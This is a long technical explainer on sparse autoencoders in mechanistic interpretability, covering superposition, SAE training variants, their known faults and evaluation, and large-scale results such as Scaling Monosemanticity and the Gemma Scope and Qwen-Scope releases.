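# Sparse autoencoders for interpreting language models, and the case for methods beyond them

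## Why researchers look for features instead of reading neurons

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal workings of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites a list of numbers that the larger model computes at some point as a sum of a few directions, drawn from a learned dictionary that may hold thousands or millions of them. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one concept a person can recognise, such as a language or a kind of programming error. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to reverse engineer what trained networks compute. It spread quickly after 2023, and researchers now argue over whether to make it more efficient, supplement it or replace it. Both the method and the argument go back to an older difficulty, which is that a network's neurons, its most obvious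 parts, are hard to interpret.

### Activations and neurons in a transformer

Most language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running vector for each one, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own. Each layer reads from it through a linear map and writes back by adding its result. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the earlier layers have added. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. An activation is the vector that the model computes at one layer for one token, such as a token's residual stream after the twelfth layer.

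Attention layers move information between tokens. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which contain the neurons, work on each token separately. A neuron takes the dot product of the stream with its own input weights, which is large when the stream points in the same direction as the weights. It then applies a nonlinear function to get its output, a single number. The simplest common function, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The layer multiplies each neuron's output by a fixed direction belonging to that neuron and adds the result to the stream. One MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, about a hundred neurons per dimension have written to the same stream.

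It is reasonable to check whether individual neurons mean something, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately and so gives its axis a special status. The residual stream has no such axes in theory, since one could rotate it, along with every matrix that touches it, and the model would behave identically. Trained models depart from this somewhat, which Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tentatively attribute to Adam, the training algorithm, because it normalises each coordinate separately. Still, there is little reason to expect any particular coordinate of the stream to mean something.

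### Neurons with several meanings

Some neurons in image classifiers respond to one recognizable thing. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, studied the classifier InceptionV1 and found neurons that detect curves at a particular angle and others that detect dogs' heads. They also found a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. When they generated images to excite this neuron, they got whiskers and cat eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, so it isn't detecting some subtle visual property that these things share. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic. Following a computation through such neurons is harder still, because if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

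Neurons in language models look harder to interpret. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reviews earlier attempts, including one in which GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the roughly 307,000 neurons of a GPT-2 model. The explanations captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 neurons, under 2%. A better explainer might have raised that figure, but the post reports no known case of a serious attempt on a realistic image or text model failing to find polysemantic neurons.

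InceptionV1 also offers a hint about the cause. One of its layers has a pure car neuron, which responds to windows above and wheels below. The next layer spreads the car signal over neurons that mostly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues thought this looked deliberate in some sense, since the network already had a pure car neuron before the mixing. They guessed that the mixing saves neurons, and called it superposition.

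### Concepts as directions

If single neurons are the wrong unit, the usual alternative is a direction, meaning a weighted combination of many neurons or coordinates. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, vectors that stand for words: subtract the vector for "man" from the vector for "king", add the one for "woman", and the result lies near "queen". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, generalise this into a picture of the whole activation. Each feature i has a direction wᵢ, and when features are present with strengths x₁, x₂ and so on, the activation is

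h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + …

The linear representation hypothesis is that a network represents features as directions in its activation space. One argument for it is that a neuron in the next layer computes a dot product, so it can detect a feature in a single step if the feature lies along a direction, and generally cannot otherwise. The hypothesis remains an assumption, and some concepts seem to need more than one direction. Researchers also have no agreed definition of a feature. "Cat" and "car" should count as features and "cat plus car" should not, but it is hard to say why. Elhage and colleagues lean towards defining a feature as any property that a sufficiently large network would reliably give a neuron of its own, though they acknowledge that this is slightly circular.

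### Three features in two dimensions

A space with m dimensions has room for only m perpendicular directions. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent more than m features by giving them directions that overlap slightly, and the overlap causes little interference because most features are absent most of the time.

The smallest instructive case has three features in a plane. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the theory by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), uses this example. The three feature directions have length 1 and are 120 degrees apart. The dot product of each direction with itself is 1, and with either of the others it is −½. We read a feature back by taking the dot product of h with its direction and applying a ReLU. If each feature has strength 1 when present, the results are as follows.

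| Features present | Activation h | Dot products with w₁, w₂, w₃ | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | w₁ | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | w₁ + w₂ | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one feature present, the other two pick up interference of −½ each, which the ReLU sets to zero, so the readout is exact. With two equally strong features present, the readout identifies the right pair but at half strength, because each interferes with the other. If one were less than half as strong as the other, the readout would miss it. With all three present at equal strength, their directions cancel and the activation is the same as for an empty input, so no decoder can tell those two cases apart.

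How much this matters depends on how often features coincide. If each is present independently with probability p, then at p = 0.5 four in seven inputs with any feature have more than one, and the scheme mostly fails. At p = 0.01 the share is one in a hundred. A more cautious design gives two features a dimension each and drops the third. Its expected squared error is p, because it misses the third feature whenever that feature occurs. The triangle's squared error is ½ when exactly two features coincide and 3 when all three do, so its expected error is 1.5p² + 1.5p³. For p = 0.01 that is about 0.00015, against 0.01 for dropping a feature, and the triangle has the lower error for any p below roughly 0.46. The scheme works for rare features because the error from collisions shrinks roughly with p², while the error from dropping a feature shrinks only with p.

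The ReLU is essential here. Without it, every single-feature input causes errors in the other two readouts, and the triangle's expected error at p = 0.01 rises to about 0.015, which is worse than dropping a feature. Shi and colleagues show the same effect with two features at opposite ends of a line. No linear readout recovers more than half of either feature's variance, however rare the features are, but a ReLU readout becomes nearly perfect as they get rarer.

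Three directions in a plane overlap heavily, but directions in a larger space can overlap much less. Among d directions of length 1 in m dimensions, some pair must overlap by at least √((d − m)/(m(d − 1))). This gives ½ for three directions in a plane and about 0.04 for 4,096 directions in 512 dimensions. That is only a lower limit, and interference adds up when many features are present together. Still, for any small overlap allowed, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with the dimension.

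Elhage and colleagues tested whether training finds such arrangements, using toy networks that squeeze synthetic features through a narrow layer and then reconstruct them, with a ReLU at the output. Each feature was zero with a set probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1, and the loss weighted errors on more important features more heavily. With five features and two dimensions, when no feature was ever zero, the network stored the two most important features at right angles and ignored the rest. When features were zero 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. Neighbouring features in a pentagon overlap positively, which a ReLU alone does not remove, so networks in this regime also learned a negative bias that lets the ReLU set weak outputs to zero. Networks without the ReLU never stored more features than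 they had dimensions.

Superposition can therefore happen under fairly natural conditions, but it is unclear whether it explains large language models. Elhage and colleagues themselves called it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Polysemantic neurons do not settle the question, since they have other possible causes. In a simple example from Shi and colleagues, two features start on the axes of two neurons. Rotating the pair of features by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features, although the features' directions are still perpendicular and nothing is in superposition. The superposition hypothesis remains the standard motivation for sparse autoencoders, but it is in dispute, and researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire challenged it directly in 2026.

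### The sparse coding problem

If superposition does hold, each activation is a sum of a few features out of a great many, and the researcher knows neither the directions nor the strengths. Recovering both from a large collection of activations is the sparse coding problem, also called dictionary learning. Find a matrix D, whose columns are the directions, and for each activation h a code z with few nonzero entries, such that

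h ≈ Dz.

In practice, researchers minimise the squared error ‖h − Dz‖² plus a penalty on codes z that spread their weight over many entries. The columns of D must have a fixed length, since otherwise making them longer and the codes smaller would lower the penalty without making the codes any sparser.

When D has more columns than h has dimensions, infinitely many codes can reproduce the same activation, so we choose the sparsest. In the triangle example, when features 1 and 2 are present, every code of the form (1 + t, 1 + t, t) reproduces h exactly. If strengths cannot be negative, the sparsest of these is (1, 1, 0), which is correct, whereas the ReLU readout was off by half. If negative strengths are allowed, the sparsest is (0, 0, −1), which is wrong. When all three features are present, the sparsest code is all zeros and misses them all. Searching for a sparse code therefore improves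 on a simple readout only to the extent that the assumptions about the features are right.

The idea comes from the study of vision. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, asked why cells in the primary visual cortex respond to small, oriented edges. They took patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten photographs of natural scenes and learned 192 patterns from which to rebuild them, minimising reconstruction error plus a penalty for spread-out codes. The algorithm found a code for each patch and adjusted the patterns slightly after every hundred patches. After some 400,000 presentations, nearly all the patterns were localised, oriented edges at various scales, much like the responses of the cells. Principal components analysis, the standard tool for finding the main directions in data, does not give this result. Olshausen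 and Field also tested their algorithm on artificial images built from known sparse parts, and it recovered the parts even when they overlapped. Their 1997 paper, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, examined codes with more elements than the input has effective dimensions, which is the case that applies to superposition.

Engineers in signal processing had meanwhile been writing sounds and images as short sums of elements from fixed dictionaries, such as sine waves or wavelets, and found that dictionaries learned from data could give shorter sums. Even when D is known, finding the sparsest code means choosing which columns to use, and there are more than 10²⁹ ways to pick 10 columns out of 4,096. The problem is NP-hard, which means that no fast method solves every case unless many other problems that computer scientists believe intractable also have fast solutions.

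The mathematician Anna Gilbert presents the proof in her lectures, *Algorithms for sparse analysis*, and credits it to Natarajan in 1995 and Davis in 1997. It starts from a puzzle known to be hard: given a set of items and a list of triples of those items, can one choose triples that cover every item exactly once? Each triple becomes a column of D, with a 1 for each of its three items and 0 elsewhere, and h is a column of ones. Because each column covers only three items, a code with a third as many nonzero entries as there are items can reproduce h only if no two of the columns it uses overlap. The triples for those columns then solve the puzzle, so a fast method for finding sparsest codes would also solve the puzzle quickly. *NP-hardness of ℓ0 minimization problems* (Nguyen, Soussen and colleagues, 2019) extended the analysis to codes without negative entries, the kind that sparse autoencoders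 normally produce.

This is a worst-case result, and Gilbert stresses that natural dictionaries are far from arbitrary. If the columns overlap little, methods that need little computation do well. Orthogonal matching pursuit, for instance, picks the column that best matches h, fits it, subtracts the fit, and repeats on what is left, refitting all the chosen columns each time. Another approach penalises the sum of the absolute strengths instead of counting the nonzero ones, which turns the search into a problem that standard software solves efficiently. The extra computation can greatly reduce the number of dimensions needed. According to Shi and colleagues, a single linear readout that must work for every combination of k active features needs a number of dimensions that grows nearly as k². With sparse optimisation, the number can grow in proportion to k, up to a logarithmic factor.

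Those guarantees require knowing the dictionary D. Interpretability researchers have to learn D from the activations, and a dictionary can reconstruct the activations accurately without being the one the network uses.

### From word vectors to language models

Researchers brought sparse coding to language through word embeddings. In 2018 Sanjeev Arora and colleagues showed that the vector for an ambiguous word such as "tie" is close to a weighted sum of vectors for its separate senses, and used sparse coding to recover those senses. The same year Anant Subramanian and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on word vectors to get dimensions that people could interpret. These embeddings give each word one fixed vector, so the dataset is no larger than the vocabulary. A transformer computes a new activation for every token in every context, and running a separate sparse coding search for each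 of billions of activations takes a lot of compute. A sparse autoencoder avoids the search by learning one quick encoding step that it applies to all of them.

Two papers applied the method to transformers within weeks of each other in autumn 2023. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues worked mainly on the residual streams of small open models. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic decomposed a transformer's only MLP layer, which had 512 neurons, into more than 4,000 features.

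## How a sparse autoencoder is trained

The two 2023 papers describe much the same training method, and most later SAEs change one part of it. Researchers collect activations from a language model, whose weights stay fixed, and train a network with one wide hidden layer to rebuild each activation from a few latents.

### Encoding and decoding an activation

The researcher first chooses a site in the model, such as the residual stream after a given layer or the output of an MLP layer, and runs the model on a large body of text to get the activation there for every token. The Hugging Face user sohumsen describes a small run, which used 200 million tokens and one consumer graphics card, in the model card *SAE: Gemma-2-2B Layer 12 Residual Stream*. Gemma-2-2B is an open model from Google whose residual stream has 2,304 dimensions. At two bytes per number, the activations for all 200 million tokens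 would fill about 920 gigabytes, so many training programs compute activations as they go instead of storing them.

The SAE turns each activation h into a code z, and the code into a reconstruction h′:

z = f(W_e h + b_e)

h′ = Dz + b

Each latent works like an MLP neuron, with its own row of W_e as input weights and its own bias. The nonlinear function f is ReLU in the original design. The decoder multiplies each latent's output by that latent's column of D and adds up the results. The fixed vector b accounts for what all the activations have in common. sohumsen's SAE has 16,384 latents, about seven for every dimension, and roughly 75 million weights.

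Gradient descent adjusts W_e, b_e, D and b together to minimise the average of

‖h − h′‖² + λ‖z‖₁

over the activations. Here ‖z‖₁, the L1 norm, is the sum of the latents' absolute strengths, and λ sets how much accuracy the training gives up for a sparser code. (Transcoders use a similar loss but try to match a layer's output instead of its input.) What researchers really want to keep low is L0, the number of active latents. But a small change in the weights almost never changes that number, so it gives gradient descent no direction to follow. L1 does.

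Suppose a dictionary has three directions in a plane, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), each of length 1. The codes (1.2, 1.6, 0) and (0, 0, 2) both rebuild the activation h = (1.2, 1.6) exactly. The first has an L0 of 2 and an L1 of 2.8, and the second has an L0 of 1 and an L1 of 2. With λ = 0.2 the penalties are 0.56 and 0.4, so the code with one latent has the lower loss. Because each direction has length 1, the strengths in any exact code must add up to at least the length of h, which is 2 here. No exact code can therefore have a lower L1 than one that uses a single latent pointing straight along h.

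### Shrinkage

The L1 penalty also lowers the latents' strengths below their true values. Suppose the third latent alone codes this activation, with strength z. The loss is then (2 − z)² + 0.2z, which is lowest at z = 1.9, not 2. The loss falls only from 0.40 to 0.39, but training still favors the lower strength. In general, the loss is lowest when the strength is λ/2 below its true value. With λ = 0.2, as here, this reduces a strength of 2 by 5% and a strength of 0.2 by half, and it sets any strength of 0.1 or less to zero.

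Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) found in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* that multiplying the latents' strengths back up after training does not fully correct the shrinkage caused by the sparsity penalty, because the penalty also pulls the encoder and decoder directions away from their best values. Their fix is based on the fact that an encoder both determines which latents are active and estimates how strong they are. Only the choice of latents needs a sparsity penalty.

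A Gated SAE computes two numbers for each latent. The first passes through a step function, the gate, which outputs 1 or 0. The second passes through a ReLU, and the latent's strength is the product of the two outputs. The L1 penalty applies only to the positive part of the first number. A step function passes no gradient back, so the reconstruction loss can't train the gate. An extra loss term therefore trains the gate's inputs to reconstruct the activation through a frozen copy of the decoder. The two computations share their directions and differ only in scale and bias, so a Gated SAE needs only two extra parameters per latent and about 50% more compute per training step.

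Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared Gated SAEs with ordinary SAEs on models of up to 7 billion parameters. They gave the ordinary SAEs dictionaries 50% larger to even out the compute. The Gated SAEs eliminated shrinkage and needed about half as many active latents for a similar reconstruction. It is less clear whether their latents were easier to understand. Raters, who mostly did not know which SAE a latent came from, scored 342 latents as uninterpretable (0), maybe interpretable (1) or interpretable (2). The Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average, with a confidence interval that reached down to zero.

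Because the two computations share their directions, a Gated encoder is equivalent to an ordinary encoder that uses JumpReLU instead of ReLU. JumpReLU outputs its input unchanged above a threshold and zero below it. A ReLU can set weak inputs to zero only through a negative bias, which also reduces the strong ones. Later in 2024, members of the same Google DeepMind team built SAEs that use JumpReLU directly, with a learned threshold for each latent. Their loss penalises L0 itself. Since L0 provides no gradient for training, they estimate one from the inputs close to a threshold.

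### Setting the number of active latents

With an L1 penalty, the researcher picks λ and finds out only after training how many latents are active on a typical token, so getting a particular L0 takes several attempts. A TopK SAE drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest inputs to the nonlinear function, setting the rest to zero. Dropping the penalty also avoids shrinking the latents' strengths. The idea dates from 2013, and in 2024 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used it to train an SAE with 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4.

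TopK's drawback is that it gives every token the same number of latents, regardless of how many the token needs. BatchTopK instead keeps the Bk largest inputs across a batch of B activations, so the number can vary between tokens. After training, it replaces this selection with a fixed threshold estimated during training, so that a token's code doesn't depend on the other tokens in its batch. The table applies each rule to the same inputs, for three latents on two tokens.

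| Rule | Token A: inputs 2.0, 1.1, 0.4 | Token B: inputs 0.9, 0.3, −0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 2.0, 1.1, 0.4 | 0.9, 0.3, 0 |
| ReLU with a bias of −0.5 | 1.5, 0.6, 0 | 0.4, 0, 0 |
| JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5 | 2.0, 1.1, 0 | 0.9, 0, 0 |
| TopK, k = 1 | 2.0, 0, 0 | 0.9, 0, 0 |
| BatchTopK, k = 1 | 2.0, 1.1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

No rule is best on every measure. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, reports that BatchTopK reconstructs activations better than TopK, but that comparisons between BatchTopK and JumpReLU on Gemma-2-2B gave mixed results for damage to the model's predictions. Performance can also depend heavily on k. In one synthetic test that the survey describes, a TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of the known features with k = 20 but only 23.4% with k = 50. Matryoshka SAEs, which nest small dictionaries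 inside larger ones, are designed to address a separate problem, which is that latents change with dictionary size.

### Dead latents

During training, some latents die, meaning they stop responding to any activation. If a ReLU latent's input is negative on every activation, its output is always zero and its weights receive no gradient, so it stays dead. The same happens in a TopK SAE to a latent that is never among the top k. As a result, a dictionary may use far fewer directions than its nominal size.

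One way to revive dead latents is resampling. At intervals, Bricken and colleagues gave new weights to latents that had been silent for a long time, pointing them towards activations that the SAE was reconstructing badly. Gao and colleagues instead used an auxiliary loss that trains only the dead latents to reconstruct h − h′, the error left by the live ones, which gives the dead latents a gradient again. With care, a small-scale run can end with no dead latents, as sohumsen's did.

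Monod (2026) argues that these repairs treat a symptom, and that dead latents come from combining an L1 penalty with a shallow encoder. When a dictionary has more directions than dimensions, the code that minimises the L1 loss is unstable, and a single encoding step is poorly suited to computing it. If this is right, more varied training data would not be enough to keep latents alive.

### Measuring error and sparsity

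Researchers usually describe a trained SAE with three numbers, which they measure on text that the training did not use. L0 is the count of nonzero latents, averaged over tokens. Explained variance compares the reconstruction error with the error from guessing the average activation h̄ every time:

1 − Σ‖h − h′‖² / Σ‖h − h̄‖²

The run on Gemma-2-2B kept 100 latents active per token, and by the end of training its reconstructions explained 85% of the variance.

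Explained variance treats all errors of the same size alike, although some may change the model's output a lot and others hardly at all. For the third measurement, the researcher therefore replaces the activation h with the reconstruction h′ at the chosen site, runs the remaining layers as usual, and records how much worse the model predicts the next token. Papers often report this as loss recovered, on a scale where 100% means the predictions are as good as with the original activation and 0% means they are as bad as when the activation is replaced with zeros.

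Loss recovered can make an SAE look better than it is, because replacing a whole activation with zeros raises the loss enormously. Suppose a model's cross-entropy loss is 3.0 normally, 13.0 with zeros and 3.2 with the SAE's reconstruction. Loss recovered is 98%, but the rise of 0.2 means that the model gives the correct next token about 18% less probability on a typical prediction. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (Chen, Engels and Tegmark, 2025) reports that even SAEs trained using the language model's own gradients increase the loss significantly. Its method reduces this increase by fine-tuning the language model around a finished SAE, though the model under study is then no longer quite the original.

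Allowing more active latents generally lowers the error, so a single SAE's scores mean little on their own. Researchers instead train several SAEs with different values of λ or k and plot fidelity against L0. A new design counts as an improvement if its curve lies above the old design's. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used this comparison to argue for Gated SAEs.

### The amortisation gap

An SAE encodes each activation in a single step, while classical sparse coding runs a separate search for each one. A typical search starts with all strengths at zero, changes them slightly to reduce the error, subtracts a little for the penalty, sets any negative strengths to zero, and repeats this many times. Researchers call the SAE's approach amortised inference because the encoder is trained once and then reused for every later activation. The amortisation gap is the extra loss of the encoder's codes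 compared with the best codes for the same dictionary.

The three directions from before are enough to produce such a gap. The best codes for the activations (2.8, 0), (0, 2.8) and (1.2, 1.6) use only the first, second and third latent respectively, so the third latent should be inactive on the first two activations and active on the last. But (1.2, 1.6) lies on the straight line between the other two. A latent's input W_e h + b_e changes at a constant rate along a straight line, so if it is below the activation threshold at both ends, it is below the threshold everywhere in between. No ReLU or JumpReLU encoder can therefore produce the right latents for all three activations, whatever its weights. A TopK encoder with k = 1 can, because it compares the latents with one another, but it fails on any activation that needs two latents.

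O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved a general version. Their theorem covers activations that mix up to K features, with K at least 2, when there are more features than dimensions but still enough dimensions for a search to recover the codes. In this setting, an encoder made of one linear map and one nonlinear function always leaves a gap between its codes and those the search could recover. The theorem does not give the size of the gap. In their experiments with known features, better inference gave substantially more accurate codes for little extra compute, and on GPT-2 an encoder with additional layers gave more interpretable latents.

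*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests an SAE in which each latent connects to only seven coordinates of the activation. Its encoder chose about 82% of the same latents as a one-pass form of matching pursuit. Refitting the strengths of the chosen latents lowered the relative error by 0.024 but made encoding 2.6 times slower. With an ordinary, fully connected SAE, step-by-step matching pursuit was about 11,000 times slower than the encoder.

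Locally amortised inference is an attempt at a compromise between using a shared encoder and optimising separately for each activation. Sun, Wang and Hu (2026), in *The Price of Amortized Inference in Sparse Autoencoders*, tracked several faults of SAEs through training: dead latents, latents that are active on too many tokens, splitting (several narrow latents replace a broader one) and absorption (a general latent fails to activate where a more specific one activates instead). Training for sparser codes usually made several of these faults worse at once. When Sun and colleagues replaced some or all of the encoder's work with optimisation for each activation, the faults became significantly milder, and they concluded that the shared encoder was the cause.

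LocA-SAE keeps one decoder but divides the latents into groups, each with its own encoder and its own limit on active latents. It groups latents by how much the activations that trigger each one vary in direction, putting latents with similar variation together. To measure this variation for a latent, the method scales the activations that trigger it to length 1 and averages them. The average has a length close to 1 if the activations all point the same way, and is much shorter if their directions are scattered. Encoding still takes a single pass, so it avoids the extra computation of a search.

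An SAE's dictionary, as well as its encoder, seems to limit how well it recovers features. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) mixed known features into synthetic activations and tested methods on combinations of features absent from training. A search that used the true dictionary recovered the features almost perfectly, even when there were 10,000. But when they kept a trained SAE's dictionary and replaced only its encoder with the same search, recovery hardly improved, because many of the dictionary's directions were wrong. Classical dictionary learning, which has no encoder, worked well with up to about 500 features but also deteriorated beyond that.

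The two results are compatible because Sun and colleagues counted faults in the codes, while Barin-Pacela and colleagues compared codes with a known ground truth. The encoder and dictionary are also trained together, so a weak encoder may be one reason the dictionary learns the wrong directions. Replacing the encoder with a better search after training would not correct those directions.

### Low error with the wrong features

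In the earlier example, h = (1.2, 1.6). If the model really has two features, at (1, 0) and (0, 1), which often occur together in these proportions, the true code is (1.2, 1.6, 0). An SAE that adds a latent along (0.6, 0.8) can reconstruct h just as exactly with half the L0 and a lower L1. It will score better on the standard measures overall, but the new latent represents something like "cat plus car".

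Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, a paper that appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, asked when an SAE can recover the true features at all. Their theory assumes that:

- each activation is an exact linear mix of features with no negative strengths, which occur independently and are each absent with probability S;
- features that share dimensions have directions that form opposite pairs or regular polygons, like the triangle and pentagon in the toy models;
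- the SAE has at least as many latents as there are features, uses the same weights to encode and decode, and has no biases and no sparsity penalty.

Under these assumptions, Cui and colleagues derive that the loss is lowest when the SAE's directions are exactly the true ones, but the codes can still be wrong. In one of their examples, features 2 and 3 point in opposite directions and the true strengths are (0.5, 1.0, 0.8). The opposite features mostly cancel, so the SAE's code is (0.5, 0.2, 0). Feature 2, actually the strongest, looks weaker than feature 1, and feature 3 is missing. The reconstruction error is zero, although the code differs from the truth by a squared error of 1.28. They call this shrinking too, but it comes from interference between features and not from an L1 penalty, so a gate or a threshold would not fix it.

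In the triangle arrangement, strengths of (0.7, 0.5, 0.3) come out as (0.3, 0, 0). The theorem needs a qualification here, because two equally strong features of a triangle come out at half strength, as in the earlier table, and slightly larger weights would lower the average error. But larger weights would not bring back the lost features, because scaling all the weights equally leaves the same latents active.

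Recovery becomes exact as S approaches 1, when hardly any activation contains more than one feature. SAEs on real models, however, commonly use dozens of latents per token, and features such as "Paris" and "France" are far from independent. The theory also leaves out the biases and thresholds that practical encoders use to suppress interference, so it does not show that SAEs with such encoders fail in the same way.

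As a remedy, Cui and colleagues propose weighting the reconstruction error. An ordinary SAE counts errors in every coordinate of the activation equally. Their version multiplies the error in each coordinate by a weight, which is larger for coordinates that respond to few features and smaller for those that mix many. Nobody knows which coordinates respond to few features in a real model, so they use variance as a stand-in and give higher weights to coordinates that vary more. In synthetic tests with 200 features in 20 dimensions, the weighting brought the codes closer to the true ones when features were not very sparse, and it reconstructed the activations about as accurately as an ordinary SAE.

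They also tried variance-based weights on all 12 layers of Pythia-160M, a small open language model. One language model described each latent from the text that activated it most, and another used the description to predict which other text would activate it. The weights raised the accuracy of these predictions by 0.8 to 6.9 percentage points, depending on the layer, and by 3.8 on average. This is evidence that the weights make latents easier to describe, but that could happen without bringing the latents closer to the model's own features. The argument for the weights also requires some coordinates to be purer than others, which there is little reason to expect in the residual stream.

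How each direction is scaled affects what an SAE learns. In *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, Xiao and Wilson (2026) studied the final step of a network, where a matrix turns activations into output scores. If that matrix stretches one direction 100 times as much as another, an error in the first direction adds 10,000 times as much to the squared error on the scores as an equal error in the second. Undoing the stretch loses no information. In synthetic tests where the features arose before the stretching, undoing it raised the average match between learned and true directions from 0.51 to 0.91, but in a related test where the features arose after the stretching, undoing it lowered the match from 0.84 to 0.48. Researchers don't know which case applies to a real model.

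The encoder's design also builds in assumptions about how concepts are arranged. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes each type of encoder as a projection onto a particular set of allowed codes, which suits only some arrangements of concepts. Two SAEs with the same L0 and the same explained variance may therefore find different concepts in the same activations.

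## What sparse autoencoders recover, and how that is checked

Low reconstruction error does not guarantee the right dictionary, so researchers also check what text activates each latent and how the model behaves when they change that latent. Early results from these checks made SAEs popular. More recently, researchers have compared SAEs with controls that should fail, and the controls do almost as well on several standard tests.

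### From one layer to Claude 3 Sonnet

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer twice from different random starting weights, and then trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations. They mostly analyzed the SAE with 4,096 latents. One of the transformer's neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

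To check latents rigorously, Bricken and colleagues picked a few whose subject a simple program can recognise, such as Arabic script, Hebrew and DNA sequences. Arabic script makes up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the Arabic latent is active. Among those tokens, the share of Arabic script rises from 25% where the latent is barely active to 98% where it is strongly active. The latent misses some Arabic text, such as the prefix "al-" ("the"), which activates another latent instead. No neuron picks out Arabic script as the latent does. The neuron whose activity follows the latent's most closely responds to a mixture of languages other than English.

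The researchers then set the latent to zero while the model ran, and the model became worse at predicting Arabic characters. SAE training uses only the model's activations, not its predictions, so this is independent evidence that the latent plays a part in the model's computation. In the other copy of the model, they found a latent whose activity had a correlation of 0.91 with this one's. They acknowledge that they chose these latents because they were easy to analyse. Most latents respond to subjects, such as fantasy games, that no simple program can detect.

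*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial Anthropic model. It trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. About 2% of the latents were dead in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, which left the largest with about 12 million working latents. Even this dictionary lacks latents for many concepts that Claude can use.

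The latents cover famous people, cities, and technical details of computer code. One responds to the Golden Gate Bridge and, more weakly, to similar bridges and other tourist attractions. Another responds to transport infrastructure, including trains, ferries, tunnels and wormholes. A latent for code errors responds to bugs in several programming languages but not to spelling mistakes in prose. Many latents respond to the same concept in different languages, and some respond to pictures of it, although the SAEs were trained only on text.

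Templeton and colleagues also found latents for security flaws in code, bias, deception, flattery, power-seeking and making biological weapons. They warn against inferring much from this. A model needs some representation of lying to understand a novel, and having that representation does not mean that the model lies.

Their best-known result is a demonstration of steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations as it runs. The researchers clamped the Golden Gate Bridge latent, holding it at a fixed strength c whatever the input. If the latent's normal strength is zᵢ and its direction is dᵢ, this changes the activation h to

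h + (c − zᵢ)dᵢ.

The formula leaves the reconstruction error in place. Replacing h with an edited reconstruction would also remove up to 35% of the variance, so any change in behavior could come from the edit or from that loss. With the Golden Gate Bridge latent at ten times its normal maximum, Claude described itself as the bridge. Anthropic briefly released this version to the public as Golden Gate Claude. Clamping the code-error latent at a high value made Claude report errors in correct code.

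### Open collections

Outside researchers could not repeat this work on Claude, because Anthropic does not publish its weights. They rely on SAEs that companies release for open models. The largest such release, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), includes SAEs and transcoders for every layer of the five Gemma 3 models, which have 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Each layer has SAEs for its attention output, its MLP output and the residual stream. Every layer has dictionaries of about 16,000 or 256,000 latents, and at four layers of each model the largest dictionary has a million.

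The release also includes versions for the chat models, which McDougall and colleagues made by briefly retraining the original SAEs on conversations in which Gemma answered real users' prompts. Google DeepMind's accompanying announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), reports a total of over a trillion SAE and transcoder parameters and about 110 petabytes of stored data. Its main example is a latent that seems to represent online scams and fraudulent emails.

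Alibaba's Qwen team released a comparable collection, *Qwen-Scope* (2026), which covers the residual stream at every layer of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. Its TopK SAEs have up to about 128,000 latents and allow 50 or 100 to be active at once. According to Alibaba Cloud, the training used half a billion tokens. Six of the seven models are base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) partly fills that gap by training SAEs for the assistant versions of Qwen3, using public text so that others can repeat the work.

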